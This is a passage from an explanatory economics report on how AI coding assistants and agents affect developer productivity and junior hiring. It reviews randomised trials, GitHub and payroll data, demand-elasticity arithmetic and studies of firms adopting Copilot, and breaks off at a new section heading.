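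Peng and colleagues' web server is a textbook exercise that probably appears many times in AI training data. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied real work instead in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The researchers, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source programs they helped to maintain. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

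Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent longer). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

The recordings and interviews suggest why. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also said it didn't use the unwritten knowledge that builds up around a ten-year-old program. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best, although the researchers warn that such comparisons within a small sample are only suggestive. If the pattern is real, AI helped developers least where they had the most expertise, the reverse of what premise 1 requires. But the trial included no juniors, so it can't show whether a beginner would have done better on the same million lines of code.

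The tools in that trial are now out of date, and METR has struggled to replace the result. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial worked an estimated 18 percent faster with AI (interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower). The 47 new recruits worked an estimated 4 percent faster (15 percent faster to 9 percent slower), so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

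METR calls its data unreliable, mainly because the developers who expected the most from AI stayed out of the study. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers refused to do half their work without AI at that rate. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one said they avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and a person twenty. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR concludes that the true gain is probably larger than it measured.

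In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a gain of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten a lot. The developer who gained most worked an estimated 25 percent faster. Gains seem to vary a good deal among experienced developers, which a comparison of average juniors with average seniors would hide.

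There are signs that developers at the top end gain much more. Epoch AI, a research group, examined contributions to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent whose code is public. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours unaided. However, AI models made those time estimates, and people who build a coding agent for a living are not typical users of one.

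### Who gets more out of coding agents

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) applies the same method to three kinds of AI tool, using records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task independently and return a finished change. The paper matches each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, then compares how many commits, or saved changes, each made. The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, by how active developers were beforehand.

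| Activity before adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Extra commits a week, interactive agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +85% | +217% | +105% | 0.9 |
| Second quarter | +26% | +113% | +35% | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | +21% | +79% | +17% | 3.3 |
| Most active quarter | +21% | +62% | +7% | 12.8 |

The last column is approximate because it multiplies each percentage by the group's average number of commits before adoption. In percentage terms, the least active developers gain most from every kind of tool, which resembles the results of the early trials. But the most active quarter adds about fourteen times as many commits as the least active, because it started from 20.7 commits a week, compared with 0.4. An employer paying two people similar salaries would care about the number of commits added.

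Low activity on GitHub is also a poor measure of whether someone is junior. The least active quarter will include students and hobbyists, but also senior developers who spend their weeks in meetings or whose code is private. The tools were also not assigned at random, and the matching accounts for some, but perhaps not all, of the differences between people who adopt agents and people who don't.

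Records of how people use agents include their experience, and they suggest an advantage for senior developers. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied developers who use Cursor, a code editor. According to the company that sells it, junior developers accepted more autocomplete suggestions, while senior developers accepted more of the code the agent wrote. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter article on the same research, reports that 6.6 more years of experience went with a 6 percent higher acceptance rate. If the average developer kept half of the agent's code, that would mean 53 percent instead of 50. The difference remained after controlling for role, sector and seniority. LeadDev, a trade publication, reported that experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan or an explanation instead of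 code.

Cursor's possible explanations are that experienced people instruct agents better, judge the results with more confidence, or give agents more clearly defined tasks. If the last is true, acceptance depends on the task as much as on the person. Accepting more code also doesn't necessarily make someone more productive. Sarkar found that organisations merged 39 percent more code after Cursor's agent became the default, with no significant change in how much they later reversed. But that result comes from comparing 24 organisations with the agent to 8 without it, so it can't show which developers' output rose.

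When Microsoft tested Copilot's autocomplete from 2022, junior developers took it up more readily than seniors. The order reversed in early 2026, when the company introduced Copilot CLI, an agent that developers run by typing commands. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) finds that juniors were less likely than mid-level engineers to try the agent, and seniors more likely. One developer thought it suited experienced people, who can break work into small pieces and check each result, and doubted that juniors "who 'don't know what they don't know'" could use it as well. The comparison between the two tools is rough, and trying a tool is weak evidence of gaining from it. A principal engineer in the same study, for example, described coding assignments that took five to ten rounds of clarification, at 10 to 15 minutes a round.

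The largest data set on this question comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer. Its paper *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. A session counted as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and there was hard evidence for it, such as passing tests. Novices succeeded by this measure in 15 percent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28 to 33 percent. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, against 5 to 7 percent for the rest. These figures adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value and the month.

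In this result, most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate expertise, and deep expertise adds little more. This suggests that developers benefit from agents if they have the competence that most mid-level developers and many juniors already have, and there is no sign that they need skills only a senior few possess. Expertise here also depends on the task rather than the person's job. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner, and an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce is an expert. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had a verified success rate of 34 percent, compared with 29 percent for people in other occupations.

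The method could exaggerate the importance of expertise. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and a session that goes well may make the user look more expert. The researchers also couldn't see whether anyone kept the code.

For *From Junior to Senior* (2026), researchers interviewed junior and senior developers. Two seniors complained that juniors try to push through very large changes at once, which are hard to check, and another said that seniors' changes tend to be smaller and safer. But one of these seniors also thought that some seniors are worse at steering AI than juniors who started their careers with it. Working faster can also have a downside for developers at any level. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that agents made people more productive but left them understanding their own code less well.

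None of these studies randomly assigned agents to juniors and seniors doing the same job, and none covers the models on sale at the end of 2026. All the randomised evidence comparing the two groups concerns assistants from 2022 to early 2024.

### Why firms might hire fewer of the people who gain most

Raymond and Dillon found that firms adopting Copilot hired fewer juniors. This is surprising if Copilot raised juniors' output by about 40 percent and seniors' by 7, because juniors would then have become better value for money and firms should have wanted more of them. Several explanations could reconcile these findings, and more than one may hold.

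The simplest mechanism is the productivity effect in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model. If the amount of junior work is fixed and each junior does 40 percent more, ten juniors can do the work of fourteen.

Another explanation is that firms, unlike experimenters, can take a task away from juniors altogether. Raymond and Dillon argue that coding is easier to separate from the rest of a junior's job than a senior's. A senior's coding is tied to design decisions and talking to other teams, so a firm can't take the coding away and drop the post. If AI reduces junior hiring by taking over coding, that hiring should fall in jobs that are mostly coding and hold up elsewhere, which is roughly what happened in their data. After firms adopted Copilot, the junior share of hires fell from 57 to 45 percent in code-heavy roles and rose from 54 to 68 percent in roles with less coding. A general reluctance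 to hire beginners would have lowered the share in both kinds of role.

Faster juniors would also produce that pattern, since Copilot saves the most time on work that involves the most coding. Neither the hiring data nor the trials show whether a firm needs fewer juniors because they work faster or because it has stopped giving them the work. Finding out would take an experiment that gave AI tools to randomly chosen whole teams and recorded how they divided up the work afterwards.

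Speed is a misleading measure because what people work on also changes. A junior developer who builds twice as many internal dashboards is faster, but the employer may not want twice as many dashboards. For that reason, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers to measure how much more value AI helped them create, rather than how much time it saved.

The trials also count the time spent writing code but leave out most of the time spent checking it. Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that this omission matters a lot. Across all three kinds of tool, commits rose by 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage, which means that more code is of little use without more people to review and ship it. Experienced developers usually do the reviewing. If they are the bottleneck, a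 junior who produces 40 percent more code may mostly lengthen the review queue. Raymond and Dillon suggest that the extra checking, together with work that missing juniors would have done, may offset the coding time that seniors save and leave hiring of experienced developers roughly flat.

People in the industry tend to favour the explanation that agents, unlike assistants, reward the ability to specify work and check it. The usage data give this some support, and agents may explain why junior employment has kept falling, but they can't explain why the fall began. Hosseini and Lichtinger date its start to early 2023, and the first agents in Demirer and colleagues' data appeared in February 2025. In the two years between, firms were responding to an earlier generation of tools, which helped juniors at least as much as seniors.

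Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that firms may also have been acting on gains they expected, and such forecasts can be very wrong. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result of their trial, and both groups overestimated the benefit, expecting AI to cut the time by almost 40 percent. Participants in Peng and colleagues' trial underestimated it, guessing a gain of 35 percent when the measured gain was 56 percent. A manager deciding in 2023 how many juniors to hire the following year had to make the same kind of guess, for a whole team and for tools that did not exist yet.

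## Whether cheaper software means fewer developers

A manager who correctly guesses how much faster AI will make a team still has to guess how much more software the firm will want. Premise 2 is that, across the occupation, demand for software will grow too little to keep every developer employed. The number of developers in the United States has kept rising, which counts against the premise, but how strongly it does so depends on why the number has risen.

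### The arithmetic of demand

The number of developers, L, equals the amount of software produced, Q, divided by the amount each developer produces, A. In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

Δln L = Δln Q − Δln A

A 50 percent rise in productivity cuts the labour in each program by a third. Logarithms are convenient here because they make the two changes the same size, 0.405, with opposite signs.

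Suppose that prices fall in line with productivity. The elasticity of demand, ε, then gives the growth in the quantity bought as ε × Δln A, so that

Δln L = (ε − 1) × Δln A

When ε is 1, employment stays the same however productive developers become. With the 50 percent rise in productivity, customers buy 2.25 times as much software if ε is 2, and employment rises by 50 percent. If ε is 0.5, they buy only 22 percent more and employment falls by 18 percent.

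"Price" is meant loosely here. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, only 10 percent of developers work for software publishers. Many of the others build systems that their own employer uses and doesn't sell. For those systems, the price is what a project would cost, and the quantity is the number of projects that get a budget.

The simple rule also leaves out two things. Demand can grow for reasons unrelated to price, at a rate g. And firms may pass on only a share, φ, of the productivity gain, because they pay for the AI, pay seniors more or keep the difference as profit. With both included, the rule becomes

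Δln L = g + (φε − 1) × Δln A

If half the productivity gain reaches customers, the break-even elasticity is 2 instead of 1. If g is large, employment can grow even though each productivity gain reduces the number of jobs. A growing occupation therefore doesn't prove that demand is elastic.

### How the total can grow while beginners lose

In the earlier invented example, AI reduced the work in a product from 60 junior and 40 senior hours to 20 junior and 50 senior hours, with output held constant. In the table, output changes in response to the lower cost. The table assumes for now that every hour costs the same, so cost falls by 30 percent along with the hours.

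| Elasticity of demand | Output | Junior hours | Senior hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 29 | 71 | 100 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 41 | 102 | 143 |
| 3.08 | 3.00 | 60 | 150 | 210 |

Total work holds steady if the elasticity of demand for software is 1. Junior work holds steady only at an elasticity of about 3.1, because each product now takes a third of the junior hours, so customers must buy three times as much. Between those values, total work grows while junior work shrinks. At an elasticity of 2, for example, total work rises by 43 percent and junior work falls by 32 percent.

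Assuming that senior and junior hours cost the same understates how elastic demand must be to keep developers' work from shrinking. If a senior hour costs twice as much as a junior hour, the saving is 14 percent, as in the earlier example, and the break-even elasticity rises to 2.3 for total work and 7.1 for junior work. At an elasticity of 2, total work then falls slightly, to 95 hours, and junior work falls to 27.

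The table's senior column is also hard to believe as a short-run forecast. At an elasticity of 2, firms want two and a half times as many senior hours as before, but developers take years to become experienced. Firms would bid up senior pay, software prices would fall more slowly, and output would grow less than in the table. Some firms might give the work to juniors instead.

### Counting developers

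The best-known evidence against premise 2 is Bessen's count of 2.5 million American developers in February 2026. That is over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a rise of more than 5 percent a year. Productivity, which Bessen measures as American software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 through 2025. Bessen calls the recent figures suggestive, since they cover only three years.

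Output grew faster still, at about 9.3 percent a year, but Bessen does not date that figure. It can hardly refer to the years since 2022, because with productivity growing 6.0 percent a year, the number of developers would then have grown only about 3 percent a year. That is some 200,000 people in three years, half the increase Bessen reports. The figure is more likely an average since 2003, in which case output has grown nearer 11 or 12 percent a year since 2022.

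Bessen puts the rise in output per developer between 2003 and 2025 at 150 percent, or about 4.2 percent a year. If 9.3 percent is the long-run average for annual output growth, dividing output growth by productivity growth, in logarithms, gives an elasticity of roughly 2.1. At that elasticity, the table shows the occupation growing while work for juniors shrinks.

But the elasticity of 2.1 assumes that falling prices caused all the growth in demand. Smartphones and online shopping would have raised demand for software at any price. If demand had been growing by 5 percent a year for such reasons, the same data would imply an elasticity just under 1, and productivity gains would have been eliminating jobs all along. Bessen would probably object to separating the effect of new products from that of productivity, since Bessen argues that better tools help make new products possible. Demand has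 grown faster than productivity for two decades, but the data don't show how much of that growth in demand came from productivity gains.

Bessen's total is also far above the Bureau's 1.69 million. It appears to come from the Current Population Survey, in which households describe their own jobs each month. In the survey behind the Bureau's figure, employers classify their staff by occupation. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, puts software developers at 1.37 percent of employment in the Current Population Survey in 2022, or roughly 2.2 million people, which is close to Bessen's starting point.

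Leaving out the self-employed explains little of the gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections, which include them, start from 1,717,800 developers in 2025, only about 30,000 more than the count without them. Most of the difference must come from what people call their jobs. The Bureau's employer survey is also slow to show recent changes in the mix of jobs inside firms, because it pools six rounds of data from November 2022 to May 2025.

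Payrolls give a partial view of the months after February. FRED's *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services* (2026), a series from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, covers the industry that employs 29 percent of developers. The industry had 2,366,400 jobs in July 2026, 1.2 percent fewer than the 2,395,700 it had a year earlier. Nearly all of that fall came before March, and the number has barely moved since. These jobs include sales staff and accountants, and developers could be leaving contractors for other industries, so the series doesn't contradict Bessen, but it makes it harder to assume that growth of 5 percent a year has continued.

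In Australia, employment in software development rose by 25 percent after November 2022, to around 199,000, according to a government study cited in *Why developer jobs are growing and nobody can get hired* (2026), an opinion piece in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age.

### Growing, but more slowly

Crane and Soto instead ask how many jobs there would have been without a shock specific to people who code. They also use the household survey, but they study a broader group, "coders", which covers all occupations where programming is an important skill. It includes programmers, database administrators and some scientists as well as developers, and makes up about 3.7 percent of American employment. The number of coders grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1 percent a year since.

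Some of that slowdown could reflect hard times in the industries that employ coders. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculate how fast coder employment would have grown if coders had kept a constant share of the jobs in each industry. Relative to this benchmark, actual growth has been about three percentage points a year lower since November 2022 than it was before, or roughly 500,000 fewer jobs over three years. The gap widened mainly from the middle of 2024, which fits firms adjusting gradually. The same method finds no consistent slowdown in the fifth of the workforce least exposed to AI.

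Crane and Soto warn against reading the 500,000 as jobs that AI destroyed, partly because most of these people would have found other work. The estimate is also somewhat fragile. When they made the group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, about half the results lost statistical significance, though nearly all still pointed the same way.

The method picks up the labour AI saves in each industry better than any extra demand for coders that follows, which matters for premise 2. If AI makes software cheaper and a software firm grows as a result, hiring salespeople and support staff, the benchmark rises too, and coders appear to fall further behind. Crane and Soto's own historical example is bank tellers. After cash machines spread, tellers became a much smaller share of bank staff, but cheaper branches led banks to open more of them, and the number of tellers held steady. The method correctly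 detects the harm to tellers from cash machines, but not the demand for tellers that the new branches created.

The 1 percent growth for coders is still hard to reconcile with the 5 percent for developers. One percent a year on a base of 5.7 million adds about 170,000 people in three years. If the two sets of figures are comparable and developers alone gained 400,000, the other coding occupations must have lost more than 200,000. Some of the new developers may therefore have had another title before.

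The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects slower growth than Bessen has recorded. Its *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* projected 15.8 percent more developers over that decade. The bureau now projects 10 percent for 2025 to 2035, or about 1 percent a year.

### Why the pattern might break

Bessen takes the main objection from the history of textiles. During the nineteenth century, machines removed most of the labour needed to make cloth. Cloth became so much cheaper, and people bought so much more of it, that the number of textile workers grew for over a century. By the middle of the twentieth century people had most of the cloth they wanted, so lower prices added few sales and further automation cut jobs. Employment in steel and cars also grew for decades before it fell.

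This can happen without any change in the technology. Suppose the number of units customers buy is 100 minus the price, and the price is the number of labour hours each unit takes. At a price of 80 they buy 20 units, which take 1,600 hours of work. At 50 they buy 50 units, which take 2,500 hours. At 20 they buy 80 units, which take 1,600 hours again. The elasticity of demand falls from 4 to 1 to 0.25 as the price drops. Someone who had seen only the rise in hours would have had no reason to expect the fall.

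Bessen thinks software is still in the first half, because customers still want new and better products. Kapoor and Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology, give a reason to expect this to last. Farm jobs collapsed because people can eat only so many calories, whereas the amount of software has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. Demirer and colleagues found less encouraging evidence in four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not. People have only so many hours to spend on their phones. This evidence is less relevant to the internal systems most firms would like to improve, which never appear in an app store.

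Productivity may also rise too quickly for demand to keep up. Bessen argues that if productivity could rise by 150 percent while employment grew, "a mere 50 percent improvement" should not reverse the trend. But at the pre-2022 rate, a 50 percent gain took over ten years. AI may produce the same gain in two or three years, and businesses need time to think of new products and build them. For this reason, Crane and Soto expect demand to be more elastic in the long run than in the short run. The occupation could shrink for some years and then recover, but the recovery would come too late to help people who graduated in between.

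Some earlier tools took over whole tasks, although a common objection to historical comparisons is that only coding agents do this. Bessen lists automated testing, cloud computing and open-source software among the earlier tools and treats AI as the latest of them. A developer who installs a free open-source component hands over a whole task, and power looms took whole tasks from weavers. The rule above gives the same result whether a productivity gain comes from faster typing or from a machine doing the job, as long as some human labour remains in each program. But the source of the gain has a large effect on who does that labour, which is why the junior column in the table differs so much from the total.

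The rule breaks if no human labour remains, because employment is then zero whatever the demand. Bessen accepts this, but answers that for the near future people will still have to design new products and verify that the software matches the design. Past employment figures can't support that claim, because it depends on AI's abilities and on what customers and regulators will accept. Premise 2 could come true through full automation even if demand for software never weakened.

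In a milder version, software still needs people but not developers, because outsiders like the hospital administrator with the rota program build their own. Kapoor and Narayanan are betting against it, pointing out that people made the same prediction about the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL. They think the barrier was always judgement rather than syntax. They concede that today's software engineers may not be the people who end up getting computers to do new things.

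### The shrinking number of computer programmers

Strong demand for software evidently does not protect everyone who makes it. Employment has already fallen among computer programmers, who mostly carry out other people's designs. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026) gives the household survey's count of full-time employees who were computer programmers as 689,000 in 2000, 422,000 in 2022 and 352,000 in 2025. About four fifths of the loss came before ChatGPT, while software output was growing several times over.

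It is less clear whether AI has sped up the decline. The number fell by about 0.8 percent a year between 2003 and 2022, then by about 6 percent a year over the next three years. But 2022 was unusually high. Measured from 2021, the fall is only 2.3 percent a year, and the number rose by 27,000 between 2024 and 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a further fall of 6 percent over the decade to 2034.

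Much of the decline in programmers may be a change of label, which makes it a less clear warning for junior developers, whose work also leans towards writing code. Employers reported only 92,230 programmers in May 2025, about a quarter of the number who describe themselves that way, so most self-described programmers probably work under another official title, often "software developer". A programmer whose firm reclassified the job that way in 2010 would have moved from one series to the other while keeping the same job. Neither series separates these reclassifications from job losses.

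## Employment and hiring by age and seniority

Testing premise 3, that the losses fall on juniors, requires records that separate beginners from everyone else, which head counts of the whole occupation don't do. Three American teams have such records, one sorting workers by age and the other two by job title and career history. All three find that firms have hired fewer juniors without pushing more of them out, but they differ considerably on the size of the fall. Two of the teams cover the whole economy, so only part of what they find is about software.

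### Payroll records by age

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. The August 2026 revision of their study follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at firms with unbroken records from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers divide occupations into five groups by AI exposure, based on the AI model GPT-4's rating of how far a language model could take over or speed up each occupation's tasks. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants, receptionists and customer service staff.

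Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The study's headline figure is a 19 percent relative decline, meaning that the exposed groups had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the others. About half of that decline comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, which include nursing and truck driving.

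Older workers show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 percent, well within the range for less exposed jobs. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Since 2022, both hiring and separations have slowed for every age group. Among young workers, separations slowed at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, so the employment gap between these jobs comes from hiring rather than departures.

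The fall is steeper for software developers. In conference slides from January, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 dropped by 20 percent between late 2022 and September 2025. This is worse than the 19 percent headline figure, which is a shortfall against other occupations rather than an actual loss of jobs. ADP Research, the payroll company's research arm, reported the same 20 percent drop as of July 2025, when the number of developers aged 26 to 30 was mostly flat and older groups were growing.

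A year later the decline had spread beyond the youngest developers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study's charts every month, still shows a large decline among developers aged 22 to 25 in July 2026, along with a modest decline in the next-youngest groups and growth in the rest. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard*, a note for ADP Research, that across all jobs highly exposed to AI, employment at ages 26 to 30 was 2.6 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. At ages 22 to 25 it was 4.3 percent lower, the thirty-third month in a row of year-on-year decline.

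AI may have begun to replace people with a few years' experience, but some of the fall in their numbers would happen anyway as smaller groups of new hires get older. A firm that hired fewer 23-year-olds than usual in 2023 has fewer 26-year-olds than usual in 2026, even if it treats people in their late twenties as it always has. Headcounts by age can't show whether the firm let those people go or never hired them.

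### Weak points in the payroll evidence

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary for general readers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) present their results as descriptive and say the data alone can't establish how much of the gap AI caused. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the comparison. The table gives several estimates of how far employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth.

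| Comparison | Gap | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll data, no adjustments | 17.9 points | Yes |
| Same, adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation | 9.1 points | Borderline |
| Same adjustment, larger sample of firms with a shorter history | 5.9 points | No |
| Within the same firms | About 5 or 7 percent, depending on the choice of firms | No for 5, yes for 7 |
| National household survey, 2022 to 2024 only | 2.2 points | No |

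The second and third rows show the effect of education. As an earlier section explained, adjusting for it may remove either a rival cause or part of AI's own effect. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young workers' employment has fallen overall, and by a similar amount in more and less exposed jobs, which also casts some doubt on the AI explanation. Most developers are graduates, so this is the closer comparison for software. It suggests that graduate jobs in general have become harder to get. But education doesn't account for everything, because in occupations with few graduates, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and rose in the least exposed.

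The fourth row compares jobs within each firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm, such as a hiring freeze. This was the study's original test, and in the November 2025 version Brynjolfsson and colleagues led with an estimate of this kind, a 16 percent relative decline. They have since improved how they match job titles to occupations and fill in missing ones, and the estimate for the most exposed fifth, which includes developers, has shrunk. With the filters they used in August 2025, it went from a clear fall of about 11 percent to a fall of about 5 percent that could be due to chance. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, at about 12 percent. Part of the overall gap may therefore come from young people in exposed jobs working at firms that cut back generally.

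The last row uses the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. The gap in the payroll data over the same two years is 13.2 points, six times the survey's gap. Most of the difference comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which include software publishing and computer systems design, the gaps nearly match, at 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the payroll data. The payroll findings are therefore much better supported for software than for the economy as a whole.

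Some of the fall also reverses a pandemic boom. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020, and has since dropped about 30 points. The researchers calculate that 13 of those points returned it to its 2018–2019 level and the other 17 took it below that level. They stress that it had already returned to that level by November 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years, which a simple return to normal wouldn't predict. But they also found in February 2026 that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concludes that earlier declines probably had causes other than AI.

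The sample leaves out some employers that young developers might have joined. It includes only firms that used ADP throughout the study period, so start-ups founded since 2021 don't appear, and it has few firms with under ten employees. About 30 percent of records lack a job title, which the researchers fill in from the worker's earlier or later records where they can. Without that step, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations is down 8 percent instead of 12.

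Two findings make AI a more plausible cause. The 19 percent shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier by the same measure, so it grew while AI tools improved and spread. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs also fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states with the highest Claude use relative to workforce size, and least in the states with the lowest. This second finding could equally reflect where technology firms are. Adjusting for interest rates or remote work changes the estimates little in these data.

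### Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

The payroll records don't identify employers, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which firms use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger are able to roughly identify those firms. They use LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements gathered by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. Revelio ranks every position by seniority.

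The researchers identified adopters by searching the advertisements for "integrators", people hired specifically to build generative AI into a firm's work or to run it there. They flagged advertisements by keyword, then had a language model judge whether each job was for an integrator. A firm with at least one such advertisement counts as an adopter. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had adopted. They made up 3.7 percent of the firms but about 16 percent of employment, because large firms are more likely to adopt.

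They then compared the change in junior employment at adopting firms with the change at other firms. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that employment in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI, as junior employment did from 2015 to 2022. From the first quarter of 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower than the comparison implied. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters than at other firms since 2015 and continued to do so.

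A firm in trouble might cut back on juniors and seniors alike, so Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared the two groups at the same firm in the same quarter. This comparison cancels out anything that affects both groups equally or affects juniors across an industry. They again found a relative fall in junior employment of about 9 percent at adopting firms. The fall at these firms was larger in occupations highly exposed to AI, where it can do more of the work. By early 2025, junior employment in those occupations had fallen about 7 percent relative to junior employment in other occupations.

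Most of this came from slower hiring. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave than juniors elsewhere, and slightly more of them were promoted. If firms had been replacing existing staff with AI, separations should have risen. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that junior employment fell most among graduates of middle-ranking universities and less among those from the most and least prestigious ones.

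The main weakness of this evidence is that firms chose whether to adopt AI, and the adopters were larger and already adding senior staff faster. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that the fall in junior employment begins about two quarters after a firm's first advertisement for an AI integrator and reaches 8 percent after eight quarters, with no sign of it in the two years before the advertisement. They also find that junior employment at adopters didn't react more to changes in monetary policy. Some other shock could still have reached juniors at ambitious large firms in early 2023, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues' adjusted estimates show no clear effect.

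Even if AI did cause the 9 percent, it isn't an estimate of how many junior jobs the economy lost. If adopting firms turned away 100 juniors and other firms hired all of them, the comparison would count the same 100 people twice, once as a fall at the adopters and once as a rise at the others, although nobody would be out of work. The researchers mention this problem. They also note that many firms counted as non-adopters have staff who use AI without telling anyone, which would make the measured gap too small.

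### A natural experiment with contract dates

Firms that buy AI tools differ from those that don't. Among the 5,425 firms that Raymond and Dillon study, those that had bought GitHub Copilot by June 2025 expanded their software engineering staff by 15.6 percent between 2021 and 2022, before Copilot was on sale to them, compared with 10.3 percent at the other firms. Because the adopters were already growing faster, a simple comparison makes Copilot appear to increase employment, associating adoption with 1.8 percent more software engineers.

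Raymond and Dillon used the review dates in GitHub's contracts as a natural experiment, because the dates led some firms to adopt Copilot sooner than others for reasons unrelated to hiring. All the firms already paid for GitHub Enterprise, a service for storing and managing code that isn't itself an AI tool, and each had agreed on its review date with GitHub before Copilot launched. At the review, GitHub could offer Copilot to the people who decide on the firm's new software, so a firm with a review in the spring of 2023 got the offer months before a firm with a review in the autumn. Because this timing worked roughly like random assignment, the researchers could compare hiring at firms that had reached their review with hiring at firms that were still waiting.

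Twelve months after a review, the share of firms with Copilot was 19.3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Technical hiring was about 8 percent lower, or −0.087 in logarithms. Since only about a fifth of firms had adopted because of the review, the whole fall must have come from that fifth if Copilot caused it:

−0.087 / 0.193 ≈ −0.45

The 36 percent fall given in the first section is a change of −0.45 in logarithms. The estimate involves dividing by a small number, which magnifies the error as well as the effect, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 65 percent. For software engineering alone, the estimated fall is 35 percent after four quarters, with an interval from 0.4 to 67 percent. Hiring didn't detectably change in systems and infrastructure jobs, where people set up and run the machines and networks that programs depend on.

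The calculation works only if the review affects hiring solely through Copilot. But a review might also prompt a firm to cut costs more generally. Raymond and Dillon therefore checked the same firms' hiring of accountants and financial analysts, whose work is exposed to generative AI but who have no use for Copilot. That hiring didn't fall, so general cost-cutting is an unlikely explanation, although this check would not detect cuts confined to the technology budget.

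The comparison also gets harder over time. Firms renew these contracts about every 12 months on average, so nearly all must have had a review within a year or so of the launch. Few can have been left for comparison by the time the earliest firms reached twelve months, which probably contributes to the wide intervals. The findings come from slides that Raymond and Dillon presented in July 2026. They cover large companies in the Americas and Europe, with 8,292 workers and 47 years in business on average. The 36 percent applies only to firms whose decision to buy Copilot depended on the timing of the review. Firms that rushed to buy it, or would never have bought it, may have behaved differently.

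### Junior status or coding-heavy work

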